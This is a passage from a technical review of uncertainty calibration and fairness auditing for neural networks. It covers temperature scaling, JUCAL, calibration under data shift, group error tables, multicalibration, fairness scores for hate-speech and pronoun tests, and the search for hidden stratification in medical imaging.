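Guo and colleagues' networks were mostly overconfident, but some newer ones are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image networks on ImageNet and found that the three newer designs' average confidence was lower than their accuracy. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4 points, compared with 81.8% and 3.8 points for an older design, the Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 points for the Vision Transformer.

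One constant can only correct a mismatch that most cases share. It cannot fix the network in the three-bin example, because any change that improves the estimates for difficult patients makes those for easy patients worse. With two classes, it also leaves the ranking of patients by confidence unchanged. For the network that gave every answer 93% confidence, the best temperature is 1, which changes nothing, so the gap for group B remains.

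### Correcting noise and disagreement separately

An ensemble can have two calibration problems at once. Each member may be too cautious about familiar patients, while the members agree too closely about unfamiliar ones. Raising the temperature of the averaged prediction makes the first problem worse, and lowering it makes the second worse. *JUCAL* proposes a method of the same name, short for joint uncertainty calibration, that uses two constants:

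p(x) = (1/M) Σ softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄(x) + c₂ f_m(x)] / c₁ )

Here f_m(x) is the scores from member m, and f̄(x) is the average of the M members' scores. The constant c₁ is a temperature applied to every member, and it mainly adjusts the aleatoric part. The constant c₂ adjusts the epistemic part by moving the members' scores apart if it is above 1 and together if it is below 1. A program tries many pairs of values for c₁ and c₂ and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out data.

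For example, take two members and two possible diagnoses. For one patient, the difference between the two scores is 2 in both members. For another, it is 3 in one member and 1 in the other. The table gives the ensemble's confidence:

| Score differences | No correction | Temperature of 3.1 | c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 88% | 66% | 88% |
| 3 and 1 | 84% | 63% | 63% |

The temperature lowers confidence for both patients. JUCAL can lower it only for the patient on whom the members disagree.

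The main experiments tested ensembles of fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million weights on six text-classification tasks. Each task had a full training set and another one-tenth the size. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20% at the same coverage. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 models with temperature scaling. JUCAL took a few minutes on an ordinary processor and needed only the models' output probabilities.

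These are good results for such a small change, but not all of the gain comes from the second constant, since applying an ordinary temperature to each member before averaging also produced smaller prediction sets and better rankings. The experiments covered text and image classification with fairly large held-out sets, and *JUCAL* leaves chatbots to future work. A hospital with a few hundred labelled patients would have less data for choosing the two constants.

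### How calibration changes when the data change

A network that passes all these tests on familiar data may fail them at a new hospital. Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind in 2019. They trained networks on clean photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. The table gives the ECE in percentage points on CIFAR-10. A quarter of the distorted versions had an ECE above the upper quartile:

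| Method | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Temperature scaling worked under mild distortion but lost much of its benefit under strong distortion, where the ensemble did best. Every method became less calibrated as the distortion grew. On advertising data with scrambled categories, temperature scaling gave slightly worse Brier scores than no correction.

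Hekler and colleagues tested image networks on the original ImageNet test set and on a second set of photographs collected in the same way. On the second set, the ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher for the older designs but 2.2 to 3.7 points lower for the newer ones.

This improvement comes from two errors that cancel. Suppose a network gives 80% confidence but is right 90% of the time. A new scanner then lowers its accuracy to 80% without changing its confidence, so the network becomes perfectly calibrated by accident. If the hospital had first used temperature scaling to raise the confidence to 90%, the network would now be 10 points overconfident. Hekler and colleagues observed this effect in EVA, a newer network. At the two strongest levels of distortion, its ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than with no correction.

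The newer designs lost this advantage on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs to classify skin lesions and distorted the test images, calibration error again rose as accuracy fell, even in the newer networks. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on calibration results from everyday photographs.

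Roschewitz and colleagues provide the best evidence on realistic changes. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks and tested them on shifts such as new scanners, different patient populations and different staining of tissue samples. Starting from a foundation model (a large network already trained on broad data) improved the uncertainty estimates regardless of the correction method, and so did averaging several networks.

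For single networks, the most reliable correction was temperature scaling on the held-out data plus unrelated pictures of textures, about one for every ten held-out images. This helped even with medical scans. For ensembles, adding the pictures often made calibration worse, and it was better to apply ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging. In many of the tasks, corrections that improved calibration on shifted data made it worse on familiar data, so a hospital may have to choose whether to favour patients who resemble those in the training data or patients who don't.

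Tests of newer methods still rely heavily on artificial distortions. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a lower ECE than most competing methods at every strength of distortion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also reports good calibration for Llama3-8B, a language model, after fine-tuning it on one set of questions and testing it on three others. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that findings from artificial distortions may not hold for realistic shifts. In their tests, methods designed for shifted data did not consistently beat simpler ones. A small labelled sample from the new hospital is better evidence than any of these benchmarks.

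### Why epistemic uncertainty has no true value to test against

All the tests above compare predictions with outcomes. Haußmann and colleagues explain that this works for predictive uncertainty, because we can observe whether a new result falls inside its predicted interval, but not for uncertainty about a model's parameters, because we can't observe their true values. The epistemic part of a prediction's uncertainty is hard to test for the same reason. It describes how far the network's probability might be from the right one, but a patient's record contains only whether the disease was present.

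Comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot separate the epistemic part of the uncertainty from the rest, even in a simple case. Suppose the two members of one ensemble output 90% and 10% for a patient, while both members of another output 50%. Both ensembles have an average forecast of 50%, so the ECE, Brier score and log loss of the average are identical whatever happens to the patient. But the entropy formula attributes about half of the uncertainty to disagreement in the first ensemble and none in the second. JUCAL's second constant does not solve this problem, because the program chooses it to improve the average forecast and has no separate target for the epistemic part.

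Researchers therefore use stand-in tests. The most common is out-of-distribution detection, the test with unfamiliar images that Hofman and colleagues used to compare methods. Evidential networks were among the worst performers, which supports earlier doubts about whether their evidence is meaningful.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that being unfamiliar and being hard to classify are different properties. In one experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A distance-based measure scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from familiar images, barely better than guessing, because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats. Across 14 ImageNet models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar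 images can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones, because a photograph that contains several objects has high uncertainty even if it comes from the training distribution.

Li and colleagues also argue that a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty could fail this test. With enough training data, the posterior over the weights becomes so narrow that disagreement disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They showed this with a Laplace approximation over the last layer of a network, which became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. This argument is strongest for models like theirs, in which familiar data can determine all the adjustable weights. But in Young's two-input example, data at one input never reduces the uncertainty at the other, so a good estimate should stay high there.

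Other indirect tests also have limitations. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) rejects out-of-distribution detection for its experiments and instead tests whether disagreement ranks prediction errors. But errors also come from noisy outcomes. If a model has learned with certainty that a coin is fair, its epistemic uncertainty should be zero, yet it will still mispredict half the flips. *JUCAL* checks whether the estimates shrink with more data. With ten times as many training examples, the epistemic part fell substantially on all six tasks for ensembles of 50, while the aleatoric part showed no systematic fall. This is the expected pattern, but it doesn't show that the estimates are the right size.

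An uncertainty measure that does well on one proxy task may not do well on another. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information was best at detecting unfamiliar images, but that the best measure for withholding doubtful predictions depends on how the user counts errors.

An auditor can design a stand-in that is more relevant to bias. If the hospital can retrain its ensemble, it can remove most of group B's records from the training data and compare the ensemble's disagreement on group B's test patients before and after retraining. The disagreement should rise, and if it barely changes, low disagreement in the original ensemble is no evidence that the hospital had enough data on group B.

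## Comparing uncertainty and error between known groups

If the hospital has recorded who belongs to group B, the auditor can run the calibration tests on each group separately. This requires held-out patients with known diagnoses from every group. For each group, the auditor lists the number of patients, the accuracy, the average confidence and the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### The group table

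Two networks could have the accuracies from the first section and still differ in how sure they are about group B:

| Group | Patients | Accuracy | Confidence, network 1 | Gap (points) | Confidence, network 2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 95% | 94% | −1 | 94% | −1 |
| B | 1,000 | 75% | 76% | +1 | 93% | +18 |
| All | 10,000 | 93% | 92.2% | −0.8 | 93.9% | +0.9 |

Network 1's average confidence is 18 points lower in group B than in group A, so the hospital could notice the problem before checking any diagnoses. Network 2's average confidence is almost the same in both groups. Its overall gap between confidence and accuracy is under one point, because group A has nine patients for each one in group B, and their slight underconfidence offsets much of the overconfidence in group B. The hospital can find the 18-point gap in group B only by checking the diagnoses of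 that group's patients.

Small groups make these figures unreliable. The 95% margin for a measured accuracy a in n patients is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

For an accuracy of 75%, the 95% margin of error is 2.7 percentage points with 1,000 patients and 12 points with 50. Comparing the best group with the worst adds another problem, because chance makes their measured accuracies differ even when all groups have the same true accuracy. If four groups of 50 patients all had a true accuracy of 75%, the highest and lowest measured accuracies would still differ by about 13 points on average.

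Some auditors merge the smallest groups. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) had very few X-rays from American Indian or Alaska Native patients and from Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, so the error bars for these groups were large. The researchers also computed the results with both groups counted as "Other". Merging narrows the error bars, but it can hide a problem in either group, so an auditor should report the separate figures too.

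The formula for the margin also assumes that the cases are independent, but several X-rays of the same patient are not. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A test that treated each image as independent still found a significant difference in false-positive rates 52% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Resampling whole patients with all their images reduced this to 5.2%.

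### Four combinations of error and uncertainty

The table gives the most likely reading of each combination for one group compared with the others:

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low error** | No sign of a problem, provided the labels are right | The network is too cautious, and doctors may order needless tests |
| **High error** | Only labels reveal the problem; look for a shortcut or another systematic error | The uncertainty is a useful warning; look for thin data or noisy measurements |

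Network 1 puts group B in the bottom right cell and network 2 puts it in the bottom left.

In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023) used artificial datasets to show that a network can have equal error in two groups but unequal uncertainty, and vice versa. In one dataset, a variational network was 95% accurate in both groups, but its aleatoric uncertainty was more than four times as high in one of them. In another, it was 74% accurate in one group and 93% in the other, although its aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same (0.33 and 0.32) and its epistemic uncertainty was equal to four decimal places. This second case is close to the hospital's situation with network 2. Each group had at most about 40 test cases, so the accuracies are rough, but a 19-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

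Kuzucu and colleagues also trained a network on COMPAS, a much-studied set of records of American defendants, to predict who would reoffend:

| | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 3,175 | 2,103 | 1,175 | 4,997 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 68% | 77% | 68% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 34% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Reoffenders missed | 25% | 66% | 67% | 39% |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.230 | 0.158 | 0.160 | 0.205 |
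| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |

Accuracy was nearly equal for black and white defendants, but the errors went in opposite directions. An audit table therefore needs false positive and false negative rates as well as accuracy.

High epistemic uncertainty does not always mean a shortage of data. It was higher for black defendants and for men, even though these groups had more records. It was also more than four times as high for defendants under 25 as for those over 45, although the two age groups had about the same number of records. Kuzucu and colleagues suggest that biased labels may have raised the uncertainty, but they did not test this.

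A simpler explanation is that the same disagreement between scores produces a larger spread of probabilities near 50%. A small change d in a network's score moves a predicted probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d at a probability of 50% and only 0.09d at 90%. About 52% of the black defendants in the data had reoffended, so many of their predictions were probably close to 50%. To avoid this effect, an auditor can compare the uncertainty of predictions for patients from different groups who have similar predicted probabilities.

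Average uncertainty also doesn't show whether the uncertain predictions are the wrong ones. To check this, the auditor can compute the ranking score within each group. *SpatialUQ* (2026) reports such an audit for 25,596 chest X-rays. The score was 0.784 for both women and men. By age, one network scored 0.820 for patients under 40 and 0.751 for those aged 60 to 80, but a second network had the opposite pattern, scoring 0.772 and 0.794. So an auditor can't assume that a result for one network will hold for its replacement, even on the same patients.

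### Why calibrated predictions can have unequal error rates

An auditor might want a network to be calibrated in every group and also to make the same errors in every group. Usually no network can do both. Suppose a network gives every patient either an 80% or a 20% chance of disease, is perfectly calibrated in both age groups, and flags the patients at 80%:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
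|---|---|---|
| Given an 80% chance | 500 | 200 |
| Given a 20% chance | 500 | 800 |
| Have the disease | 500 | 320 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 680 (6%) |
| Sick patients missed | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 320 (50%) |

A predicted 80% chance of disease means the same thing at any age, but the network misses half of the younger patients who are sick because disease rates differ by age. Several researchers proved in 2016 and 2017 that a score calibrated in two groups cannot have the same average for sick patients in both groups and the same average for healthy patients in both, unless the groups have equal disease rates or the predictions are perfect.

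For a network that only flags people, the connection is

false-positive rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − v) / v × s

where r is the share of people with the outcome, v is the share of flags that are right, and s is the share of people with the outcome whom the network flags. In the COMPAS test, v was almost equal, at 69% for black defendants and 68% for white defendants. The published error rates imply that r was about 39% for white defendants. If v had been 69% and s had been 75% in both groups, the formula would still give false-positive rates of about 36% for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. The actual gap of 24 points was wider because the network also flagged a much larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

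*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) argues that unequal error rates do not necessarily indicate discrimination. In its example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecaster gave the first city's dry days a much higher chance of rain than the second city's, but nobody could have told in advance which days would be dry.

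The argument depends on what information the network could have used. If a cheap extra blood test would separate the sick younger patients from the healthy ones, the 50% of missed cases are avoidable, however well calibrated the network is. The choice also depends on how the hospital uses the output. A doctor who weighs the probability against other evidence needs it to be calibrated. If the software only sorts patients into flagged and not flagged, patients don't benefit from calibration, and the error rates matter more.

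### Checking the threshold before retraining

Groups can have different error rates because of the threshold, even if the network separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every group. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models, each a simple classifier that used features from one of nine public image networks. Each model used one threshold for all patients. For every group, they measured the false-positive rate and the ranking score, the chance that an image with the disease gets a higher score than one without it.

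Two American hospitals had recorded race. Within either hospital, none of the 117 models had a significant difference in ranking between race groups. False-positive rates did differ significantly, in 107 models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 points between the highest and lowest group, and in 54 models at the other, with a median gap of 6 points.

A group with a lower false-positive rate could still have more of its disease missed. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13% of healthy images from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% from white patients. But they also caught only 50% of the disease in Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 70% in white patients. The shared threshold was in effect stricter for Hispanic or Latino patients.

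Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that a hospital should examine its thresholds before retraining a model. Pretraining the image networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each race hardly changed the gap, which supports this advice. But they did not test whether separate thresholds would work. Their finding about ranking is also weaker than it looks, because at the first hospital the difference in ranking had to be about 0.08 to reach significance for a typical model, and the median observed difference was 0.06. The study could have missed real differences of that size.

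Their results also show why an auditor should make a separate table for each hospital. When they pooled the patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant ranking difference by race. The race groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.

A developer who decides to equalise error rates should calibrate the model first. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found in its tests that adjusting the decisions of calibrated models gave fairer results than adjusting those of uncalibrated ones.

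### Multicalibration

A network's predictions can be calibrated for a group and still harm some of its members. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a lender who assigns everyone in a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. The predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, but they hurt the members who are very likely to repay.

Checking each recorded attribute separately doesn't solve this. Suppose a network gives 400 patients a 30% chance of disease, with 100 patients in each cell of this table:

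| Actual disease rate | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 50% |

The rate is 30% among men, women, younger patients and older patients, so separate audits by sex and by age would both find perfect calibration. But the prediction is off by 20 percentage points for every combination of sex and age.

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a long list, which can include overlapping groups and combinations such as women over 65. For a prediction x, a true probability p* and a tolerance α, it requires

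| v − average of p* among members of S with x = v | ≤ α

for every group S on the list and every predicted value v, apart from values that very few members receive. Conformal methods for overlapping groups do something similar for coverage. The procedure works on the output of any existing network:

1. Divide each group's held-out patients into bins by predicted probability, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the disease rate.
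2. If the gap in any bin is larger than α, shift all the predictions in that bin to remove it.
3. Repeat until no bin in any group has a gap larger than α.

The developer also has to save the shifts. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes storing them in a list and applying them in the same order to each new prediction.

The procedure must end, because every shift reduces the squared error. Raising the predictions for older women from 30% to 50% in the example reduces their average squared error by 0.2² = 0.04. The squared error can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of shifts can be larger than α. For the same reason, multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate overall, unlike many other fairness corrections.

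With limited data, however, repeated shifts can fit noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues first derive a rough limit on the number of labelled examples needed, then improve on it. The rough limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a long list of groups is practical. But it also grows with the sixth power of both 1/α and 1/γ, where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Halving the tolerance would therefore multiply the rough limit by 64.

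Multicalibration would correct network 2's confidence for group B, but it might not correct any of the network's 250 wrong diagnoses. If the network has no information that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, multicalibration can only lower its confidence from 93% to 75%. Doctors would then know to be careful with these patients, but group B would still have five times the error rate of group A.

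### Hate-speech models and the people who label the data

Some researchers want to use uncertainty itself as the measure of bias. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested eight specialised models and three general language models on detecting hate speech. They used two datasets in which several people had labelled each message: SBIC, with 44,671 messages and about three labels each, and CREHate, with 1,580 messages and about 27 labels each. They compared white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women among the people who labelled the messages, not among those the messages targeted.

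They concluded that uncertainty reveals hidden biases against non-white people which accuracy-based measures miss. In SBIC, their main score was higher for both non-white groups than for both white groups in 10 of the 11 models. But the way they calculated this score gives several reasons to doubt that it shows bias in the models.

The score starts from the difference between two Brier scores, one computed with a single person's label and the other with the majority's label. With K possible labels, this difference simplifies to

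δ = (2/K) × (p_majority − p_person)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to that label. The next step keeps only whether δ is negative, zero or positive. A model that gives the majority's label 51% and the person's label 49% therefore gets the same result as one that gives them 99% and 1%. The main score discards exactly the information about confidence that it is supposed to measure.

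If a person agrees with the majority, δ is zero for any model. About 95% of the labels in SBIC and 90% in CREHate agreed with the majority. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of negative, zero and positive values of δ for all labels and the distribution for one group. Much of the score therefore depends on how often the group disagrees with the majority, which has nothing to do with the model. In CREHate, the scores for non-white women were between 0.0015 and 0.0018 for ten of the 11 models, as one would expect if the scores mainly reflected how people labelled the data.

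The comparison also favours large groups. The overall label distribution includes every group's labels, so a group that supplied most of them will automatically be close to it. A small group's distribution will also differ more from the overall distribution by chance.

The second dataset, CREHate, does not support a general bias against non-white people. Non-white women had the highest score of the four groups for most models, but non-white men had the lowest for 10 of the 11. The exception is probably a copying error, because its four group values are identical to those of a different model on SBIC.

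Urbinati and colleagues describe the approach as unsupervised, but it needs each person's label, sex and ethnicity. They also report that the score does not correlate with accuracy. Their evidence is a t-test, which compares two averages and does not measure correlation.

Their datasets could still support a proper audit. For each group, an auditor could compare the model's confidence in its answers with how often members of the group agree with them. If non-white women agreed with 70% of the answers the model gave at 90% confidence, and white men agreed with 90% of them, the model would be overconfident about the judgement of non-white women.

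### Adding confidence to a fairness test for language models

A test by Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, does use the size of a model's confidence. It gives a language model pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The physician praised the nurse for her quick response" and the same sentence with "his", and asks whom the pronoun refers to. Usual fairness tests only count right and wrong answers. The new score, UCerF, first converts the entropy H of the model's answer into a certainty between 0 and 1:

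c = (k − 2^H) / (k − 1)

where k is the number of possible answers. The value D is c if the answer is right and −c if it is wrong, and the score for the pair is

U = 1 − ½ |D_1 − D_2|

A score of 1 means that changing the pronoun made no difference to D. The table has three examples from Falcon-40B, an open model:

| Right answer | Stereotypical pronoun | Other pronoun | UCerF |
|---|---|---|---|
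| Nurse | nurse 94%, physician 0% | nurse 83%, physician 1% | 0.96 |
| Nurse | nurse 83%, physician 2% | nurse 39%, physician 37% | 0.55 |
| Physician | physician 60%, nurse 14% | physician 28%, nurse 39% | 0.80 |

A test that counts right answers would score the first two pairs as equally fair, since the model was right all four times. But in the second pair, the model was almost evenly split between the answers when the sentence used "his". If it picked its words partly at random, as chatbots usually do, it would often wrongly answer "physician" there.

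Wang and colleagues tested ten open models from 2023 and 2024 on an older set of such sentences and on SynthBias, a new set of 31,756. On the older set, Mistral-7B had the fourth-best accuracy but the second-lowest UCerF score, because it was often confident in stereotyped wrong answers. These models are too old for their ranking to matter now, but the example shows that UCerF can reveal bias that accuracy alone misses.

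A weakness of UCerF is that it gives a perfect score to a model that is equally confident and equally wrong for both pronouns. On SynthBias, the smallest model, Pythia-1B, had the best UCerF score (0.82) and the worst accuracy (65%). Wang and colleagues accept this because they regard fairness and accuracy as separate qualities, and they recommend reporting both.

A more serious problem affects the 14,132 SynthBias sentences that have no right answer. For these, D always equals the certainty c. Suppose the pronoun in a sentence could refer to either the doctor or the nurse, and a model answers "doctor" with 99% confidence for "he" and "nurse" with 99% confidence for "she". D is then the same for both pronouns, so the formula gives these completely stereotyped answers a perfect score of 1. An auditor should therefore also count how often the answer changes with the pronoun.

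### Whether correcting bias also equalises uncertainty

Developers often try to close an accuracy gap between groups by changing how they train the network. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, tested whether this also gives every group useful uncertainty estimates. They compared ordinary training with data balancing, which uses equal numbers of examples from each group, and with GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which gives more weight in the loss to the groups that the network fits worst.

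One test withheld the most uncertain predictions and measured the performance gap between groups on the rest. If a network is less accurate for one group but assigns high uncertainty to its errors, the gap should shrink as more predictions are withheld. If the gap grows, the network makes confident errors more often in one of the groups.

On skin lesions, with patients divided at age 60, the ordinary network had a large accuracy gap between the groups, which shrank as it withheld more predictions. Balancing reduced the initial gap but lowered accuracy in both groups, and the gap then grew as the network withheld predictions. A hospital that looked only at the initial gap would have chosen the balanced network, although its confidence was a worse guide for one of the groups.

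The other two tasks gave mixed results. For outlining brain tumours, neither correction gave uncertainty estimates that were fair across large and small tumours. For predicting scores on tests of Alzheimer's symptoms, GroupDRO reduced both the errors and the gap between groups. As the network withheld more predictions, this gap shrank further with GroupDRO but grew with balancing.

The smaller training set could also explain the results for balancing. Mehta and colleagues balanced the groups by discarding examples from the larger one, which cut the training set from 198 to 60 brain scans in one task and from 603 to 326 in the other. A network trained on a third of the data would probably have worse uncertainty estimates even without any attempt at fairness. To separate the two effects, they would have needed an unbalanced training set of the same reduced size. After any correction, a hospital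 should fill in the group table again, including the confidence columns. It should also try to add patients from the smaller group before discarding any from the larger one.

### Uncertainty in the fairness measure

The gap between two groups is itself an estimate. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, studied what this means for a developer who has to keep unfairness below a limit. They worked with linear and logistic regression, not neural networks. Their models first remove from the other predictors everything that correlates with the sensitive attributes, such as race, sex and age. Unfairness in the linear models is then

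R² = Var(sensitive part) / (Var(sensitive part) + Var(remaining part))

which is the share of the variation in the predictions that comes from the sensitive attributes. A penalty on the sensitive part holds this share at a target r.

The penalty achieves the target only for the single best estimate of the model. To see the spread around it, Panero and colleagues drew new samples from the data, split each into training and validation parts, and refitted the model many times on resampled versions of the training part. The unfairness on the validation data was centred close to the target, with some values above it. In a separate Bayesian analysis of simulated data, the probability that the unfairness exceeded the target was more than one half. When the sensitive attributes were more strongly correlated with the other predictors, some plausible values of the unfairness were 50% above the target.

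The spread also depends on the data. With records of 20,800 law students, models with neighbouring targets clearly differed. With COMPAS records of 5,855 defendants, the intervals for targets of 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped, so the data were not enough to tell a fairly strict model from a lax one. Some combinations of race and sex in those records contained only two people.

Even the choice of interval affects the result. In the simulations with linear regression, the ordinary bootstrap, which refits the model on resampled data, gave 95% intervals that contained the true value 89% to 94% of the time. A more elaborate double bootstrap came closer to 95% on average, but with logistic regression the ordinary bootstrap was more accurate.

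This procedure could take an extremely large amount of computation for a neural network, since the linear simulations used 100 × 20 = 2,000 refits for each dataset. How much of it a hospital needs depends on its question. Panero and colleagues point out that a regulator may ask whether a training procedure usually produces fair models, while an analyst may ask whether one particular model is fair. To assess a network that is already trained, the hospital can keep the weights fixed and resample only the test patients, which takes seconds.

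Their main practical advice, which applies to any kind of model, is to aim for a value lower than the limit in order to stay below it with high probability. Suppose a rule allows an accuracy gap of at most 5 points and the standard error of the measured gap is 2 points. To be 95% confident of complying, the hospital needs a measured gap of no more than 5 − 1.645 × 2 = 1.7 points. With a standard error of 4 points, even a measured gap of zero would not be enough, and the hospital would have to test more patients from the smaller group.

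## Searching for bias when the affected group is unknown

A table of results by group requires the grouping attribute to be recorded for every patient. Hospitals usually record age and sex, and sometimes race, but rarely whether an X-ray shows a chest drain. When nobody has recorded the relevant attribute, the auditor has to identify the affected group as well as find the error.

### Hidden stratification

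Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One label covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has marked, and the network does badly on one of them. Their main example is collapsed lungs in CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A network's ranking score for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without.

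About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment but is usually harmless with it.

A network can also do worse on a hidden group without relying on a shortcut. Another network detected 98.1% of all hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, so it missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general. In a collection of limb X-rays, a network did worst on degenerative joint disease, probably in part because the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

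A radiologist discovered the drain problem by looking through the network's errors and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. This works only if the pattern is visible and common enough to notice. Experts can instead list the important subgroups in advance and label the test cases accordingly, but they will miss any subgroup they don't think of. Both approaches take a lot of specialists' time, so researchers have automated parts of the search:

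| Method | What it looks for | Labels needed beyond those used in training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty ranking | Cases on which versions of the network disagree | None | Several versions of the network |
| Slice discovery | Clusters of similar cases with many errors | Correct answers for held-out cases | A way to measure similarity |
| Feature-space rarity | Cases with unusual features | None | A network that learns to compress the images |
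| Networks trained to disagree | Different rules that fit the same training data | About 16 new cases | Unlabelled cases from elsewhere |

### Ranking cases by uncertainty

If a network has learned a shortcut, the cases that contradict it are usually rare in the training data, so different versions of the network should disagree more about them. An auditor can sort the cases by epistemic uncertainty and look for features that are common at one end of the list and rare at the other.

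*Visual bias mitigation driven by Bayesian uncertainties* (Stone, 2024) used uncertainty to look for bias in CIFAR-10S, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In five classes, 95% of the photographs are grey, and in the other five, 95% are in colour, so a model can use colour as a shortcut to predict the class. Photographs that didn't fit this pattern made up 5% of the data, but 20% of the tenth with the most uncertain predictions and less than 2% of the tenth with the least uncertain predictions.

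At these rates, a sample of 1,000 photographs would include 50 exceptions that contradict the shortcut, and 20 of them would be among the 100 most uncertain photographs. Exceptions would be four times as common in that group as in the whole sample, but the other 80 photographs would be uncertain for different reasons. The auditor could also easily miss the pattern. The exceptions are grey in five classes and colour in the other five, so neither kind need be over-represented in the top 100. The auditor would have to sort each class by uncertainty separately.

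*Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project, tested four planted cues one at a time. The task was to tell the letter "s" from the letter "t", and each cue appeared in 95% of the images of one letter and 5% of the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average uncertainty was higher for images that contradicted the cue in every test:

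| Planted cue | Increase in average uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Texture of the letter | 0.15 |
| Square in a corner | 0.16 |
| Image resolution | 0.09 |
| Grey instead of colour | 0.20 |

Stone traced the difference to the network's final classification layers. In the earlier layers, the parts that responded strongly to the square were not consistently more uncertain than the others. A Laplace approximation over the last layer might therefore be enough to detect such a cue, although Stone sampled all the weights, which takes more computation.

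Uncertainty is harder to interpret on realistic data. In photographs of people doing sports, Stone found that it also reflected factors such as unequal class sizes and variety within a class. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the faces with the least uncertain predictions were mostly well lit, facing forward and lighter-skinned. Those with the most uncertain predictions varied in lighting, pose and image quality as well as skin tone. An auditor could use the ranking to identify several possible groups to test, but could not tell from it which of these features caused the uncertainty.

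The method can also fail if the disadvantaged group is common in the training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation* (2022), Stone's first paper on the method, defines a minority group by how uncommon its attributes are, not by how badly it is treated. Stone later warned that the link between disadvantage and uncertainty may disappear when a dataset contains many examples from the disadvantaged group. The newer method in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses an evidential network to look for shortcuts, so an auditor should check how much its results depend on the regulariser.

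### Clustering the errors

A slice is a group of examples that share an attribute, and slice discovery searches for slices with unusually many errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. A separate model converts each held-out image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar lists.
2. A clustering program groups the images by these numbers, the network's predictions and the correct labels. Each cluster then contains similar images with similar errors.
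3. The program compares each cluster with a list of phrases and picks the closest description. This is possible because the model in the first step also converts text into the same kind of numbers.

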